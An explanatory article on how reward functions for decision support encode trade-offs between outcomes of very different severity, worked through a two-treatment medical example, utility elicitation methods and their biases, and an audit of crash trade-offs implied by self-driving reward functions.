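# Specifying numerical reward functions for decision support when outcomes differ greatly in severity

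## What does a reward function ask of the person it serves?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of a decision process. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning and automated planning, branches of artificial intelligence in which a computer searches for the course of action with the highest expected sum of rewards. The numbers represent what somebody wants. Sometimes a scale for them already exists. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that trades shares, which can count its gains and losses in money. Medicine has no such scale, so someone must decide how many points to give for relieving a symptom and how many to subtract for a death.

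A decision-support system computes or compares courses of action for a user who makes the final choice. The numbers in its reward function have to come from outside the system, and they should come from the user, whose preferences it ought to serve. Suppose the user is a patient with a painful condition that is not itself dangerous, who can take one of two treatments, once. The figures in this example are invented.

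| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | 80% | 50% |
| No relief | 19.5% | 49.9% |
| Death | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Treatment A is more likely than treatment B to relieve a patient's pain, but it is also more likely to kill the patient. Two patients may accept the same probabilities and still choose differently, because the probabilities don't measure how bad death is compared with living in pain.

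### States, actions and rewards

Planners usually write such problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor. In the patient's case, the states are "in pain", "relieved" and "dead", and the actions are A and B. The columns of the table give the transition probabilities, so only the rewards are missing.

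The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the state is then a sufficient summary of the past. Modellers can often satisfy this assumption by adding information to the state. For example, if an earlier bad reaction to A changes the odds of each outcome when A is tried again, they can make "in pain, reacted badly to A" a separate state.

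The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. A reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as one received now, so with γ = 0.95 a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much. Modellers typically leave out discounting when a process ends after a fixed number of steps, as the patient's does.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Its value in a state is the expected sum of rewards, discounted where that applies, from that state onward. For a policy that takes action a in state s,

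V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation. Value now equals the reward of this step plus the discounted average value of wherever the process goes next. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state at once, and every finite discounted MDP has at least one that never needs to randomise.

Reward and value are easy to mix up, but one can be low when the other is high. A week of chemotherapy has a low reward because the week is miserable, but it may have a high value because it makes years of health more likely.

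### Lotteries and the number that decides the case

Each treatment is what decision theorists call a lottery, a set of outcomes with a probability for each. They usually compare lotteries by expected utility. To calculate it, they assign each outcome a number and average the numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

A ranking of the outcomes is not enough to choose between A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two lotteries. The first offers even chances of outcomes valued at 2 and 4, and the second offers even chances of outcomes valued at 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second lottery now has the higher average, 5 against 3. So the patient who reports only that relief is better than no relief, and that no relief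 is better than death, has not given enough information to make that choice.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to measure preferences. The method assumes that a person's preferences over lotteries obey certain axioms. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. An analyst offers them a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their preference scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4, and both scales describe the same preferences.

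If u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ratio of one utility difference to another is the same on every such scale, because subtracting cancels b and dividing cancels a.

For the patient this leaves a single number to find. Set no relief at 0 and relief at 1, and write death as −L. L is then the severity ratio, the loss from death divided by the gain from relief, with no relief as the starting point for both. The expected utilities are

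A: 0.80 × 1 + 0.195 × 0 − 0.005 × L = 0.80 − 0.005L

B: 0.50 × 1 + 0.499 × 0 − 0.001 × L = 0.50 − 0.001L

and A beats B by 0.30 − 0.004L. The difference is zero at L = 75. Below 75 the patient should take A, above 75 B. Head counts give the same result: among 1,000 patients, A relieves 300 more than B and kills 4 more, which makes 75 extra reliefs for each extra death.

At L = 50 treatment A leads by 0.55 to 0.45, and at L = 100 treatment B leads by 0.40 to 0.30. It is not obvious that anyone can tell by introspection whether their own L is 50 or 100. A patient with L = 75 would be indifferent between staying in pain for certain and taking a treatment that has a 1 in 76 risk of death and otherwise always brings relief. The difficulty is easier to see on a scale where death is 0 and relief is 1. No relief is then worth L/(1 + L), or about 0.980 for L = 50 and 0.990 for L = 100, and that difference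 of one hundredth is enough to reverse the advice.

Because the choice of zero and unit is free, utilities also have meaning only relative to other utilities. Two people with identical preferences over every lottery may still differ in how much they care. In the encyclopedia's illustration, one person's options might range from living hell to a dream come true, while the other's range from bad to quite bad. Similarly, two patients who both have L = 100 accept the same risks for the same relief, but they may not dread death equally. A hospital that wanted to add up its patients' rewards would need a further assumption.

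Adding 1 to the utility of every final outcome doesn't change the preferences, but adding 1 to the reward of every step does if the process stops at death. If each step is a year, a patient who lives ten years longer collects ten more points.

### One set of facts, many users

The owner of a group of lifts can choose one reward function for the software that runs them, but users of decision support differ in how they weigh effectiveness against side effects, cost and other concerns. *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) gives this as one reason why ordinary MDPs model many decision-support problems badly. The rest of the model can stay the same across users. For example, the chance that a treatment relieves pain does not depend on what the patient wants.

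*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) builds this into the reward function by adding a parameter for the decision maker's preferences. The parameter is a set of weights, summing to one, on quantities such as symptom reduction and side effects. Each choice of weights gives a different MDP with the same states, actions and transition probabilities. Putting more weight on symptom reduction favors aggressive drugs with harsher side effects over milder, less effective ones. The paper applies the method to schizophrenia treatment, weighing symptom reduction, weight gain and quality of life. The patient's L plays the same role as these weights. A clinical trial can supply the probabilities in the table, but as Lizotte and colleagues observe, the question "What is the right quantity to optimize?" cannot be answered from data alone.

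Keeping facts and preferences apart can be useful in practice, as an example from Chu and Halpern's *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Reliable Message Delivery* shows. Alice sends an assistant to meet Bob, who may be late. She could fix how long the assistant should wait. But if the assistant goes often, she may do better to provide her utility function, describing how much she values the meeting and how much she minds each minute of waiting, and let the assistant work out the waiting time from experience of Bob's habits. This requires Alice to be able to state her utility function.

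Much of clinical statistics has avoided the issue by fixing the objective in advance. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, list a range of methods for finding the best sequence of treatments from patient data, all of which, they note, require a single measure chosen beforehand, such as survival time or tumour response. They use epilepsy to show what this misses. Drugs that control seizures well enough for a patient to drive can also cause sedation and distractibility. A student in a city might give up driving for a clear head, then reverse the decision after moving to the suburbs, so the right reward function changes even though the drugs and the person are the same.

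The calculation always includes someone's trade-off, and if nobody asks the patient for L, an engineer has chosen it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the common workflow, in which engineers attach rewards and penalties to events, run the program, look at the result and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable.

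### Why the numbers are hard to give

A clinic can count how many patients a drug relieved, but it cannot count rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction" of the reinforcement learning literature, except in special settings with simple, objective measures of performance. Someone has to extract the reward function from the user, which they consider hard for three reasons.

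A reward function requires people to turn their sense of good and bad into precise numbers. Decision analysts have long known that people find it extremely difficult to quantify how strongly they prefer one thing to another. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) give the example of a seriously ill patient, who can hardly write down in advance a function that settles every trade-off between the chance of a cure and the side effects. Roijers and colleagues argue that choosing from a set of actual alternatives can be much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. That seems right for the patient with two treatments, since picking one from the table is at least a more familiar kind of task than naming L.

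The user also has to do this for every state and action. The patient's problem needs just one number because it has only three outcomes and a single decision. Regan and Boutilier's randomly generated test problems had 10 states and 5 actions, so they needed 50 rewards, and a small problem of sharing computing resources between two servers had 90 states and 10 actions, so it needed 900. Medical problems grow as fast. Five grades of pain and three side effects, each present or absent, already make 40 states before counting treatments. Models that score each attribute separately and combine the scores reduce the burden somewhat, but they require an assumption about how the attributes combine.

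People also confuse reward with long-term value, because they judge a situation partly by what it makes possible. This is sensible in everyday life but causes errors when they specify rewards. Suppose, departing from the original example, that the patient may try A if B fails, that A's odds stay the same, and that L is 50. Being in pain with A still available then has a reward of 0 and a value of 0.55, the expected utility of A. A patient asked to score that situation may well have the hope of A in mind and answer 0.55. A program that treats this answer as a reward will count the benefit of A again when it plans ahead. This raises the value of the plan "B first, then A if necessary" from about 0.72 to almost exactly 1, the utility of certain relief, even though the plan still carries a risk of death. Regan and Boutilier do not solve this problem. They suggest that users could compare whole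 policies, which would separate reward from value, but such comparisons are also demanding.

One method requires less precision by leaving parts of the reward function unspecified. It chooses a policy by minimax regret, which means picking the one whose largest possible shortfall from the best policy is smallest. Methods of this kind still assume that the user has a reward function, whether or not it is known.

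Asking a patient for a number such as L raises three questions. The first is whether people can supply one, and whether they would give the same number next week or in answer to a differently worded question. The second is whether the number exists if the patient refuses to trade any risk of death for relief, or cannot say how the two compare. The third is what a system should do when the only information available is that L lies between 30 and 300.

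## How are the numbers elicited from people, and how reliable are they?

Health economists routinely collect the kind of numbers this patient needs. They use them to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are the years a person lives multiplied by a weight for the quality of those years. Death has a weight of 0 and full health a weight of 1. If relief restores the patient to full health, untreated pain has a weight of u = L/(1 + L), as before, so any method that yields u also yields the severity ratio, L = u/(1 − u).

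### Four methods

In a standard gamble, an interviewer offers a choice between staying in a health state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills. Pinto-Prades, Martinez-Perez and Abellán-Perpiñán (2006), in *The influence of the ratio bias phenomenon*, gave 200 economics students such choices. A computer showed a 5% risk of death, then 90%, then 10%, then 80%, and so on until it had narrowed down the risk at which the student stopped accepting the treatment. The student then chose an exact figure within the remaining interval.

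If r is the risk of death at which a respondent is indifferent, the health state has a weight of 1 − r. On the patient's scale, where no relief is 0, relief is 1 and death is −L, indifference means that

0 = (1 − r) × 1 − r × L, so L = (1 − r)/r.

At the threshold of L = 75, r is 1 in 76, or about 1.3%. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* reports that researchers generally consider this method to have the strongest theoretical basis because it rests on expected utility.

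The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. A respondent compares ten years in the health state with T years in full health, and the interviewer varies T until the respondent finds the two equally good. As *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* explains, the weight is then T/10, provided that every year of life counts the same. This assumption fails for people who care less about distant years. Some states also seem worse than death, which no positive T can express. For these states, interviewers add ten years of full health before the ten years in the state, so that respondents have healthy years to give up. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* describes this variant.

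Direct rating is simpler. In *Preference-based scoring algorithm to estimate societal utilities*, participants rated five health states from 0 (the worst possible health) to 100 (full health) before doing a time trade-off. If a respondent rates death at d and a health state at x, the state's weight is (x − d)/(100 − d). Respondents give nothing up when they rate, so the ratings don't show how many years of life they would give up, or how much risk they would accept, for a ten-point improvement.

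Researchers can also infer weights from choices between pairs of options. The usual model in reward learning is the Bradley-Terry model, which Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, write as

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))).

V is the value of an option, and β measures how closely choices follow values. People choose almost at random when β is near zero and nearly always pick the better option when β is large. For the two treatments, V(A) − V(B) = 0.30 − 0.004L. Suppose patients with the same preferences choose A 62% of the time. If β is 5, L is about 50, and if β is 2, L is about 14. Choices between A and B alone show whether the ratio L is above or below 75, but not by how much. Choices between two other treatments with different odds would give a second equation, so an analyst could solve for both L and β, as long as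 β is the same for both pairs.

The answers to a standard gamble or a time trade-off translate into advice for the patient as follows.

| Highest acceptable risk of death | Time given up out of ten years | Weight of untreated pain | L | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18 days | 0.995 | 199 | B |
| 1% | 37 days | 0.990 | 99 | B |
| 1.3% | 48 days | 0.987 | 75 | Equal |
| 2% | 73 days | 0.980 | 49 | A |
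| 5% | 6 months | 0.950 | 19 | A |
| 10% | 1 year | 0.900 | 9 | A |

### Why a large ratio is fragile

Answers of 1% and 2% sound almost the same, but they give L values of 99 and 49, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. When r is small, L is close to 1/r, so doubling the accepted risk roughly halves L. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter for someone with a much worse condition who would accept a risk of about 30%, since answers of 30% and 31% give L values of 2.3 and 2.2.

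Some survey software changes the quantities it offers in steps too large to record a patient's answer accurately. The program in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* changed the risk of death in steps of 1%, which it displayed by blackening faces in a grid of 100. Its time trade-off moved in steps of one year out of twenty, so the smallest sacrifice a respondent could make was 5% of the remaining years, which corresponds to L = 19. Patients with ratios of 50 and 100 would both decline to give up a year, and the program would record the same answer for each.

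Severe outcomes also cause numerical problems. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* estimates utilities from gambles that include death. If death is set to 0 and the best state to 1, the utilities of the other states can be so close to 1 that rounding errors make them look equal. The study avoids this by setting the second-worst state to 1 during estimation and rescaling afterwards. This preserves the differences between the milder states, but it doesn't help respondents distinguish small probabilities such as 1% and 2%.

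People do not read small probabilities consistently either. A designer needs a group of at least 200 to show treatment A's risk of death in whole people, and might well write "5 in 1,000". Pinto-Prades and colleagues tested whether the size of the group affects people's answers. They asked 360 members of the Spanish public to imagine a road injury and choose between two treatments. One carried a 1% chance of a serious condition and otherwise left a milder one. The other led either to the serious condition or to full recovery within days, and the interviewers varied the risk of the serious condition until the respondent was indifferent between the treatments. Respondents who saw the figures per 100 patients accepted an average risk of 37%, while those who saw them per 1,000 accepted 17.6%. The two sets of respondents gave matching answers to the same control question, so different tastes are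 unlikely to explain the gap.

The researchers attribute the gap to ratio bias, a tendency to react to the number of people harmed and neglect the size of the group. If we treat the average answers as one person's and start from the milder condition, the loss from moving to the serious condition rises from about 1.8 to 5.0 times the gain from full recovery. The standard gambles with students also gave all four health states higher weights per 1,000 than per 100. In a related problem that economists call scope insensitivity, some respondents to willingness-to-pay surveys offer the same sum for very different reductions in the same risk.

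Chaining avoids tiny probabilities by measuring a large ratio through an outcome of middling severity. Suppose the patient accepts at most a 10% risk of losing a hand for otherwise certain relief. Losing a hand is then 9 times as large a loss as relief is a gain. Suppose also that the patient is indifferent between losing a hand for certain and a gamble with a 1 in 9 chance of death, in which survivors keep the hand and the pain. Death is then 9 times as bad as losing the hand, and L is 9 × 9 = 81. Both answers are around 10%, which is easier to think about than a 1.2% risk of death. But errors in the two ratios multiply. If both ratios are 30% too low, L comes out at 6.3 × 6.3, or about 40, and if both are 30% too high, at 11.7 × 11.7, or about 137.

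Chained answers also contain systematic errors, which do not cancel as random errors sometimes would. Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, asked 30 people, most of them students, to choose between a certain number of years in full health and a treatment that would lead to either 40 years or immediate death. The median respondent required a 90% chance of success to give up a certain 20 years for the treatment. Oliver then replaced death with a less bad outcome, such as living only 10 years, and used that intermediate outcome to calculate the value of the 20 years. Under expected utility, the direct and chained values should agree. The chained values were significantly higher in three of the four tests that changed the bad outcome, while changing only the good outcome made no significant difference. Higher values mean higher severity ratios, so chaining through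 a less bad outcome would tend to favour treatment B for the patient.

### When methods disagree

Standard gambles usually produce higher weights than time trade-offs, although under expected utility the choice of method should not matter. Many researchers explain the difference with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They are loss averse, meaning that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

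In a standard gamble the reference point is plausibly the health state that the respondent could keep for certain. Full health is then a gain and death a loss, and the weight of the state becomes

u = w⁺(1 − r) / [w⁺(1 − r) + λ · w⁻(r)].

Here λ is the strength of loss aversion, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that people give to the probabilities of gains and losses. The severity ratio is then L = w⁺(1 − r)/(λ · w⁻(r)). If these weights equaled the probabilities themselves, the correction would only divide L by λ.

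Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed corrections of this kind for the standard gamble and for certainty equivalence, a method in which the interviewer fixes the odds of the gamble and varies the sure outcome. In their experiment the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, went further and measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the value of extra years separately for each participant. Their 99 participants, students at a Rotterdam business school, imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued three health states by both methods. Two refused to give up any years, which left 97 for the analysis. The average weights were:

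| Health state | Time trade-off, raw | Standard gamble, raw | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Middle | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Worst | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

All three differences between the methods were significant with the raw weights, but none were with the corrected weights. The median loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 2. For the mildest state, correcting the standard gamble for loss aversion alone lowered the weight from 0.75 to 0.63, and correcting for probability weighting alone lowered it to 0.64.

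Agreement between the methods does not show that the corrected weights are right, especially since both corrections use the same estimate of λ. The corrected weight of the mildest state is 0.49, far below the 0.88 that Dutch researchers obtained from a national sample, although the students' raw time trade-off answers were already below 0.88. Gaps of about 0.1 between the methods remained when Lipman and colleagues fitted standard curves to the participants' answers instead of using the measured values directly. Twenty-nine participants also gave a health state a lower value than another state that was worse on at least one dimension and better on none.

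These corrections would drastically lower the patient's L. An answer of 1% gives L = 99, which favours treatment B. Dividing by a λ of 2 gives about 50, which favours A. Also correcting for probability weighting, with the median curves that Lipman and colleagues fitted, lowers L to about 24. Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates, which come from gambles over money, lower it to about 10. These last two figures extrapolate beyond the data. Lipman and colleagues measured probability weights only between 10% and 90%, so their results can't show how the patient weighs a risk of 1%. Their raw standard gamble weights also correspond to ratios of only about 1 to 3.

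Other experiments make a general correction formula look less promising. Oliver tried five alternatives to the expected utility formula on the chained gambles. Correcting for loss aversion alone reduced significant inconsistencies from three to one in seven tests, but every version that included probability weighting did as badly as expected utility or worse. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) reports loss aversion over years of life, but the utility of lost years curved in the opposite direction from the one Lipman and colleagues found. Bleichrodt and Pinto found in an experiment on medical decisions that loss aversion varied from one trade-off to another, and that most participants did not behave consistently with it. Health researchers can hardly run tests with real deaths, but Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, paid students real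 money and found that most of them saw through the framing of a payment as a loss and considered what they would end up with.

Much of the disagreement between methods seems to arise because some offer a certain outcome and others don't. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, had 65 economics students value two health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. In three of the methods, including the standard gamble, students compared a certain outcome with a gamble. In the other two, they compared two gambles. For example, a student might compare a 35% chance of living 24 years in the health state with a smaller chance of living 24 years in full health, where the alternative in both gambles was death. For the milder state, the median student was indifferent when the smaller chance was 17%, which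 implies a weight of 0.17/0.35, or about 0.49. The standard gamble gave 0.68. These weights correspond to severity ratios of 0.9 and 2.1.

The number of years at stake also affected answers in the standard gamble, where the median accepted risk of death for that state fell from 42% with 13 years to live to 28% with 38 years. Answers barely changed in the comparison of two gambles. Under expected utility, seven to nine of the ten possible comparisons between methods showed significant differences for the milder state. Prospect theory with parameters fitted to the data reduced this to three or four, but parameters borrowed from Tversky and Kahneman left six or seven. None of the theories explained all the answers.

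Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes had reported the same pattern in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, with standard gamble weights substantially higher than those from comparisons of two risky options. They suggest that respondents may favour the status quo, or may find it harder to compare two risks. The patient is choosing between two treatments that can both kill. In a standard gamble, respondents instead consider leaving a safe state for a risky one, so the resulting ratio may be too high for the patient's choice.

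### How the value of health changes with severity

The denominator of L, the gain from relief, also depends on how ill the patient already is. *Risk Preferences Over Health* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,144 people in the United States, who imagined their health as a number from 0, as bad as being dead, to 100, perfect health. They chose between a treatment with even chances of two health levels, such as 20 and 40, and each of a series of guaranteed levels in between, with effects lasting a year. Respondents tended to take the gamble when health was below about 48.5 and the guaranteed level when it was above that. The paper estimates that one unit of health is worth three times as much to someone at 50 as to someone in perfect health.

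A reward function that gives the same number of points for every unit of improvement would therefore undervalue relief for patients in severe pain, compared with patients in mild pain, and would set L too high for those in severe pain. The survey provides little evidence about death itself because the researchers kept every outcome at 20 or above. They did so because values close to zero had led to extreme answers in earlier studies, and to confusion between health and life expectancy. They also excluded 397 respondents who, across seven of the questions, always took the gamble, always took the certain outcome or gave no answer, because risk preference cannot be estimated from such answers. The published figures therefore describe about two thirds of the people who took part.

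### Learning values from choices

A system that learns from pairwise choices can wrongly attribute a choice to strong dislike of the outcome when the cause is fear of small risks. For a patient with L = 50 who treats each chance of death as though it were twice as large, the advantage of A over B is 0.30 − 0.008 × 50 = −0.10. The advantage is also −0.10 for a patient with L = 100 who takes the probabilities at face value. A program that assumes expected utility will infer a ratio of 100 for both patients.

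Tung and colleagues simulated this problem for a robot that moves among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Each of the robot's seven possible actions could lead to a range of outcomes, which the program scored on progress, smoothness, clearance, disturbance to pedestrians and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or stronger ones. The researchers trained one learner that assumed expected utility and another that estimated loss aversion and probability weighting together with the rewards.

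When the simulated users followed prospect theory, the second learner chose substantially better actions and kept improving with more data, while the first stayed at a higher level of error. When the users followed expected utility, the first learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. The test conditions were favourable to the second learner because the simulated users' choices came from the same family of formulas that it was fitting, whereas human patients may not follow either theory.

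Adding parameters can also make it impossible to determine the reward from people's choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for a model in which each choice depends on the difference in reward, the attention people pay to that difference, and a default, which is a tendency to choose one option regardless of its merits. For any set of rewards and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices exactly.

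For the patients who choose A 62% of the time, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.49. With L = 50, the value difference is 0.10, and an attention of 4.9 explains the choices without any default. With L = 100, the difference is −0.10, and an attention of 1 with a default of 0.59 in favour of A explains them equally well. A second pair of treatments no longer shows which L is right, because attention and default may differ from pair to pair. More choices of the same kind would not help either. Researchers need independent evidence about attention and defaults, which they might get by, for example, changing which treatment comes first on the screen.

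People's choices also depend on their beliefs about the risks. A patient who refuses an operation may dread death, or may overestimate the danger of the operation. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) addresses this by adding lotteries, which are choices whose probabilities the researcher states. Under expected utility, these choices depend on the person's utilities and not on their beliefs. Recovering the utilities of K outcomes requires at least K lotteries that differ enough from one another. This method separates values from beliefs but not from probability weighting, since someone can accept that a risk is 0.5% and still act as though it were larger.

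### People who refuse to trade

Some respondents will not accept any risk of death or give up any time. *Patient Perspectives of Quality Compared to Quantity of Life Regarding Orbital Exenteration* asked 51 patients about an operation that removes the eye and the surrounding tissue. Seven would accept no risk of death to avoid it, while another seven would accept a 90% risk. Eleven would not give up any of ten years of life. The average accepted risk was 40.6%, so the standard gamble gave a weight of 0.59, which here was lower than the 0.68 from the time trade-off. Because the answers varied so widely, a system that used the average would misjudge many of the patients.

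A refusal implies that r is zero and L has no upper limit. A system that took this literally would prefer B to A however little relief B brought, and would prefer no treatment to either if going untreated carried no risk. Researchers often record a less extreme value. In the studies that *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble* analyses, respondents who were unwilling to trade or gamble received a weight of 0.95, the highest possible. That corresponds to L = 19, which would lead a system to recommend A, the treatment with the higher risk of death, to patients who had refused to accept any risk of death. Refusal rates also differed between groups. In one of the studies, only 23% of caregivers would trade time to avoid a particular health state, compared with 46% of other respondents.

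The share of people who refuse to give up any time alive to avoid a health condition depends on the condition. It should not if everyone who refuses treats staying alive as a "protected value", the term psychologists use for something a person will not trade for anything else. In *What utility scores do mental health service users*, 20% of participants would give up no years to avoid the side effects of medication, but only 5% would give up none to avoid psychosis. Only five of the roughly 120 participants refused in every scenario. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 49% of 200 participants would not trade any time to avoid the chronic effects of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart), but only 13% refused to trade any to avoid chronic stroke. Many people probably refused because the condition did not seem bad enough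 to justify the smallest sacrifice on offer.

Still, people's convictions about life affect their answers. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* cites research from five centres in which people who placed more value on prolonging life gave up fewer years, and one study in which those with a strong wish to stay alive "at all costs" were reluctant to give up any. Some of them may refuse because, on reflection, they rank avoiding a risk of death above any amount of relief.

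Interviews suggest other motives too. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Australian adults explained their choices between health and length of life. All of them traded between the two in at least some tasks. Those who were reluctant to do so mentioned time with loved ones, the inherent value of life and the hope of medical breakthroughs. Respondents who hope for a breakthrough are not valuing years in the health state as described. Almost half also showed signs of a maximum endurable time, meaning that they preferred a bad state to immediate death but wanted less time in it rather than more. A single weight per year, as in a QALY calculation, cannot represent that preference.

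### Is there a preference to recover?

Correcting an answer makes sense if the person has a preference that the question distorted. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker accept expected utility as the standard for good advice and treat departures from it as measurement biases. They would rather have an interviewer work through the biases with the respondent, and propose their correction formulas for cases where that is not possible. Lipman and colleagues correct for loss aversion to bring the two methods into line, but do not claim that loss aversion is irrational.

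Critics doubt that people have underlying preferences for such corrections to recover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls the approach preference purification and argues that it implicitly divides a human being into a rational agent and a psychological shell that traps it. By this argument, dividing the patient's L by 2 assumes an inner patient who is not loss averse. If no such patient exists, the corrected number doesn't represent anyone's preferences. The respondent may have constructed an answer on the spot from the wording, the denominator and whatever else the question made salient.

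In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends preference purification without assuming an inner rational agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On the structural view, an analyst looks for a coherent set of preferences to replace an incoherent one, and does not have to guess what a perfect reasoner inside the patient would have wanted. This answers the psychological objection but leaves open which coherent set to choose. If a patient's answer to one question implies L = 50 and their answer to another implies L = 100, changing either answer could make them consistent. The critics concede in *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that Hausman does not fully endorse the position they attack.

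If the question alone determined people's answers, fitting a few parameters for loss aversion and probability weighting should not have brought the methods as close together as it did. All the students in the five-method experiment also gave the better health state the higher value. But changing the number of patients from 100 to 1,000 halved the risk people accepted, and people's loss aversion shifts from one trade-off to the next. It seems likely that most people have a stable sense of which conditions are worse and roughly by how much, but that a good part of the further precision the patient needs to choose between A and B comes from the question.

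Suppose an interviewer tells a patient who answered 1% that this answer favours treatment B, and adds how many people out of 1,000 each treatment would relieve and how many it would kill. After thinking about it, the patient chooses A. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker could say that the conversation removed a bias, and their critics could say that it created a new preference, but either way the 1% answer would be a poor guide to this patient's choice.

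## What happens when designers choose the numbers themselves?

Designers who pick the numbers themselves don't have to interview anyone, but their reward functions still contain severity ratios. A reader can recover these ratios from the published numbers by applying the standard gamble, a method normally used with people, to the reward function. The reader adds up the rewards for each of three outcomes, then computes the probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst has the same expected reward as the middle one.

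### Reading the trade-off in a driving reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *REWARD (MIS)DESIGN FOR AUTONOMOUS DRIVING*, used this method to audit reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail. In one of the 10 the car apparently could not crash, which left nine to compare. The three outcomes were a completed trip, a car left parked, and a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway. If G is the sum of rewards for an outcome, the indifference point is the chance of success p at which driving and parking score the same:

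G(parked) = p · G(completed) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of completed trips for each crash. It is also the severity ratio L, with the parked car as the starting point. A car that crashes halfway has still covered half the route, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

One research team had trained a car to cross an intersection. Their reward function gave 1 point for reaching the far side, took away 10 for a collision, and took away 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so a completed crossing scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that never moves collects 100 small penalties before the 20-second limit and scores −1. The indifference point is therefore

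p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

Under this reward function, driving scores better than parking unless the car crashes on more than 16.5% of its attempts. At that rate, the car completes about five crossings for each crash. The route is about 20 metres long, so the car drives 0.11 km per crash.

Even at ten times the reward for success, the collision penalty is too small to rule out frequent crashes. One reason is that the car loses a point for standing still, which raises the gain from driving from 0.8 to 1.8. If the car could decline the trip without losing a point, the ratio would be 12.6 instead of 5.1, or 0.26 km per crash. The larger reason is that each trip is short. Even a bad driver makes thousands of crossings between crashes, and the penalty for one crash has to outweigh the gains from all of them. Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and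 17 is equivalent to about 2,000 km per crash. The intersection designers would have needed a collision penalty of about 180,000 to require that distance between crashes.

Five of the nine reward functions give these totals:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
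| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd of pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

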